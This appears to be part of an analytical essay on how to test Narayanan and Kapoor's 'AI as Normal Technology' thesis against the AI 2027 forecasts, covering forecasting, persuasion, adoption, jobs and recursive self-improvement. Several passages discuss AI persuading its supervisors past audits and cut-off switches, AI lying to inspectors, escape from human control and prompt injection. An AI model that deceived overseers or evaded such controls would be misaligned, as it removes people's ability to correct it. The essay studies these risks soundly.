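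The wording still leaves room for argument. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how big a lead would be "meaningful", and they admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human flaws such as poor calibration (for example, being right only 70 per cent of the time when 90 per cent sure). The human team's tools matter even more, because a team that may consult the best bots can copy their answers and will never lose by much. The prediction can therefore fail only if the tools are simple.

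The prediction that AI won't forecast much better than good human teams could come true and still matter less than "AI as Normal Technology" supposes. Alexander asked one company's AI forecaster whether Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7 per cent. A second company's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Forecasts this cheap could change how firms and governments plan, even if they never become more accurate than a good human team's.

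### Alexander and the limits of human skill

In the 2025 reply, Alexander and his colleagues accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. They argued that someone writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters, someone in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 teams of superforecasters. They added that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests.

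Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that Alexander mostly "talks past" them. They had already rejected the idea that biology sets human abilities. They argued that people forecast better than their ancestors because they have better data, training and tools, and that better polling will lower the irreducible error again. They declined to reply point by point because they would probably talk past him too. Instead, they offered moderated conversations, a format they had used eight to ten times in the previous year.

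Narayanan and Kapoor are right about biology, but the argument from history doesn't need it. If better tools improve the best possible forecast, AI may be the next such tool, and people without the best AI may fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that enormous amounts of calculation don't give a machine a decisive advantage in forecasting as they do in chess, so a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly everything useful from the data. The two sides seem to understand each other on this point better than either admits. Alexander can deny that simple tools are enough, and the Metaculus scores will help to show who is right.

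### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This prediction matters more, because an AI system that could talk its supervisors into anything would make audits and cut-off switches much less useful. They write that AI will be much easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

Researchers can't easily test the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise experiments that only asked people to say whether they believed a claim or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. In a realistic experiment, researchers would have to try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics committee would approve. They can run experiments with small stakes instead. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger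 and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a person or an AI model tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The AI model succeeded more often than human persuaders who were paid for success, even when the answer was wrong and cost the quiz-taker money.

This counts somewhat against the prediction. But the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and losing a little quiz money is very different from handing over one's savings. Nobody has refuted the prediction on its own terms or really confirmed it.

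### High-stakes work

The essay also predicts that AI will keep spreading slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander's team think that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a figure of 12 per cent, the share of doctors who had asked a chatbot for a second opinion.

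Much of the gap probably comes from whom the surveys asked and what they counted, but the two sides also disagree about what adoption is. Alexander, who is a doctor, says that he and a growing number of his colleagues type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask whether it sees any problems. Those doctors have adopted AI, though their hospitals may not have made any decision about it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the doctor still makes the decision and is liable for it. To settle the matter, a survey would have to record how often the chatbot's answer changes the treatment, not just how many doctors use one.

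The prediction is also hard to disprove because "slow" is not defined by a number. It seems to be holding for systems that a hospital or court formally installs, but it looks doubtful for professionals' own use of AI.

Even a clear success wouldn't settle the larger dispute. Cotra told Narayanan that full automation takes a long time because the most conservative users, in fields such as medicine and law, are the last to adopt AI. She was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, especially from harmful uses that no regulation slows down. She also worried that AI companies would apply AI almost entirely to their own research, in which case hospitals and the rest of society would change slowly until most of the effects arrived suddenly.

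### Jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change jobs more than it eliminates them, as people move to work that machines can't yet do and, increasingly, to controlling the machines. They allow for job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation.

In May 2026 Derek Thompson cited American figures that fit this so far, with unemployment below 5 per cent and radiologist employment still rising. But they don't show that AI has shifted anyone's work, because national totals would look much the same if AI had hardly affected most jobs.

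If AI caused office jobs to decline while other jobs grew, the result would fit only part of the prediction. Work would have shifted rather than vanished, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they also expect the new work to consist largely of supervising AI and specifying what it should do, and most of that is office work. If the shift happened within a few years, it would also fit poorly with their expectation that economic change on that scale will take decades.

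Software development provides better evidence for the claim. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams. A year earlier, people had expected this to make engineers obsolete and greatly increase the amount of software. Instead, he wrote, companies still needed the engineers and released products only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. He thinks other cognitive work will probably follow the same pattern, though he says this isn't guaranteed.

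### Signs that would change Narayanan's mind

In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan what would change his view. She proposed a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would "definitely be a big shift". He said such assistants had been held back by barriers including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message hijack the system. If developers overcame all of these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he said it would significantly change his evaluation.

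Programmers already have something like this assistant. It is less clear whether people have one for everyday errands. This difference fits Narayanan's explanation, since a programmer can test code and undo a mistake, but a wrong flight costs money. Narayanan was still defending the framework in September 2026, so he evidently doesn't think the sign has appeared. The sign the two of them agreed on depends partly on what he would want to use, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether it has appeared.

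He accepted several other signs in the same conversation. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable agent for something like planning a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would also be impressed if developers created a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't meet that standard, since mathematics needs no contact with clients or courts.

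Cotra's last proposal has come closest to happening. She imagined seeing inside the AI companies and finding that they were rapidly giving AI systems authority across broad areas, including leading teams and deciding how to spend money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code it merged. That is a lot of work to delegate, but writing code is different from managing a team or a budget. In September, Anthropic's chart of how far it had automated AI development still showed the highest level at zero.

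Narayanan also told Cotra that his view on policy might change if a trial showed that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He could then see "some version of a pause" being warranted, provided it would keep the capability from attackers. He expected regular testing to give warning long before AI reached that point.

### The joint statement

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave their clearest statement of what would make the thesis fail, writing jointly with three of the *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, was published in Asterisk and grew out of a two-day workshop. The participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

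The statement defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. All the signatories broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

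A deadline around 2035 is much more than the guide offered, but the condition has two problems. A view can stop being useful without having been wrong, so the "and/or" leaves open which verdict Narayanan and Kapoor would accept. It might also be hard to tell whether the condition has been met. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and they write in the guide that people won't necessarily know, even afterwards, whether someone has built it.

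Agreement about the near future also makes the views harder to tell apart. Everyone who signed thought that early 2029 would probably look basically like 2025. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagreed strongly about later years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

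Some of the shared predictions have already held up poorly. The signatories wrote that AI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, or discover new science independently in early 2029. By May 2026, in a post on an AI-built operating system, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and their co-authors described mounting evidence that teams of agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In December an AI model settled the invariant subspace problem. The signatories may not have meant to include mathematics in science, and the thesis can hold even if capabilities progress quickly. Still, both camps underestimated how soon these things would happen.

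### Recursive self-improvement, April 2025 to September 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's statements about recursive self-improvement best show how they respond to challenges to the thesis. In their April 2025 essay, they allowed that it might be possible and might speed up the development of AI methods without limit, but argued that its effects on society would still be slow.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis so that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. They added a footnote conceding that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement occurred.

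The emphasis had changed by July 2026, when Narayanan said in his Seoul keynote that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. He told the audience to take the possibility seriously, but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan argued that Anthropic's chart didn't imply an intelligence explosion was near. He wrote that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating them, and that even full automation of research wouldn't guarantee faster progress. But he also wrote that human control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI develops AI without people. He suggested regulating that loop directly, which he considered more important and more practical than limits on computing power.

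### Scope or retreat

The July wording looks like a retreat from what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. They had said that the thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, but under the July wording it holds only until something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan's outline for the talk describes this exception as a discontinuity that makes future impacts look very different from past ones. Taken literally, that means the framework is right about AI's effects until those effects change, which nobody could dispute.

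On a kinder reading, stating this limit isn't a retreat, because every general claim has a limited range. A table of adult doses, for example, doesn't apply to babies. The footnote and the joint statement also both date from 2025, before METR published its evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so Narayanan and Kapoor stated the limit before that evidence could have pushed them to it.

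But Narayanan's exception for a "discontinuity" gives no measurable threshold, unlike the age in the dose table. The *AI 2027* team say that their model contains no discontinuities, only growth that becomes extremely fast. They compare it with Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. The whole *AI 2027* story could therefore happen without triggering the exception. A threshold based on speed would be better. Narayanan and Kapoor could say, for instance, that the framework has failed if AI takes over more than half of today's office work within five years.

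The September note is the bigger change, because it concerns policy. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor located AI's risks mainly in deployment and wanted regulators to focus there. A rule against closed-loop research would apply inside a company before it had any product to deploy. Narayanan paired this concession with a prediction he had already been making, that even if AI can do every task in most cognitive jobs, no sudden break will follow, because people will still do the essential work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. Lakatos would give him more credit if the concession had produced a new prediction, but this one does more than explain old evidence, and it could turn out to be false.

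The thesis now covers less than it did in April 2025. It is fair to call that a retreat, but Narayanan made it openly, which suggests it was honest.

### Measuring the present

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the debate over predictions can't progress much until people measure the present better. In the guide they announced plans to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs standard tests on AI agents, into an early warning system. It would identify when agents cross capability thresholds that Narayanan and Kapoor consider necessary, but not always sufficient, for major effects in a given field.

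Agents crossing the threshold in accountancy, for example, would test the thesis quite well. If accountants' work changes only gradually over the next ten years, the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real. If the profession is unrecognisable after two years, the barriers were mostly a lack of capability.

Standard tests don't suit long and messy tasks, so Narayanan and Kapoor also promote open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one large realistic job and closely examine how it did the work. Google's claim in May 2026 that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916 shows why this examination matters. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code. Google also withheld the prompt, the code and the logs, so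 nobody outside the company could check the claim.

Secrecy hampers every test of either view because the most informative data are inside the companies. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the METR assessment and redacted its best evidence, shortly before selling its shares to the public. In the joint statement, both camps asked companies to report capability trends and safety incidents promptly, and said they were working together on metrics to help distinguish the two futures.

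### Who has to prove what

Until such metrics exist, much depends on which view people accept by default. The law professor Paul Ohm thinks the phrase "normal technology" rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls AI exceptional. History supports him to some extent, because people have often predicted that a new technology would transform everything within a few years, and most of those predictions were wrong.

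In court, however, a burden of proof comes with a standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case or the balance of probabilities in a civil one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the old patterns apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise, but they set no standard for that evidence. Without one, their view could remain the default however much evidence arrived. Narayanan's answers to Cotra in a magazine interview go some way towards supplying a standard, and they deserve a more prominent place in the argument.

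The burden of proof should also vary with the claim. Someone who says that AI will double the economy every year has to explain why no earlier technology did so. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make unusual claims, above all that controlling advanced AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The history of electricity can't support that claim, because no earlier technology could lie to its inspectors, so they bear at least part of the burden of proof for it.

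### Is the superintelligence view easier to test?

*AI 2027* is easier to test than the normal technology thesis because it gives dates and numbers. Its authors graded it in February 2026 and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, argued that the most important figure was how much AI was speeding up AI research, and that this was only 17 per cent of what was predicted. By November, Lifland and his colleagues calculated that the same speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, so on this measure the forecast went from looking badly wrong to looking too cautious within a year.

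The general view behind the scenario is much harder to refute. No missed date can disprove the claim that superintelligence will come some day, because its supporters can always choose a later one. The median dates behind *AI 2027* moved later by two to four years between April and November 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The forecasters had reasons each time and published the changes, but none of the changes counted against the general view. Naam (2026) asks the sceptic's question in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and people who expect the explosion to start late and suddenly can reply that it hasn't started yet.

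Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis has the opposite problem. One AI system that escaped all human control would refute the claim that institutions can govern AI, but no number of years without such an escape could prove it. As the invented example of control showed, a long record of success is weak evidence. Popper would therefore find their core claim the easier of the two to refute in principle, though the event that refuted it might be a catastrophe.

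The most valuable claims on both sides are therefore the partial ones with dates. One is the forecast by Lifland and his colleagues that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If people are still doing the most important research at Anthropic and its rivals in 2028, and no one has deliberately slowed development, the forecast will have been wrong about the date, though it could still be right about where AI is heading.
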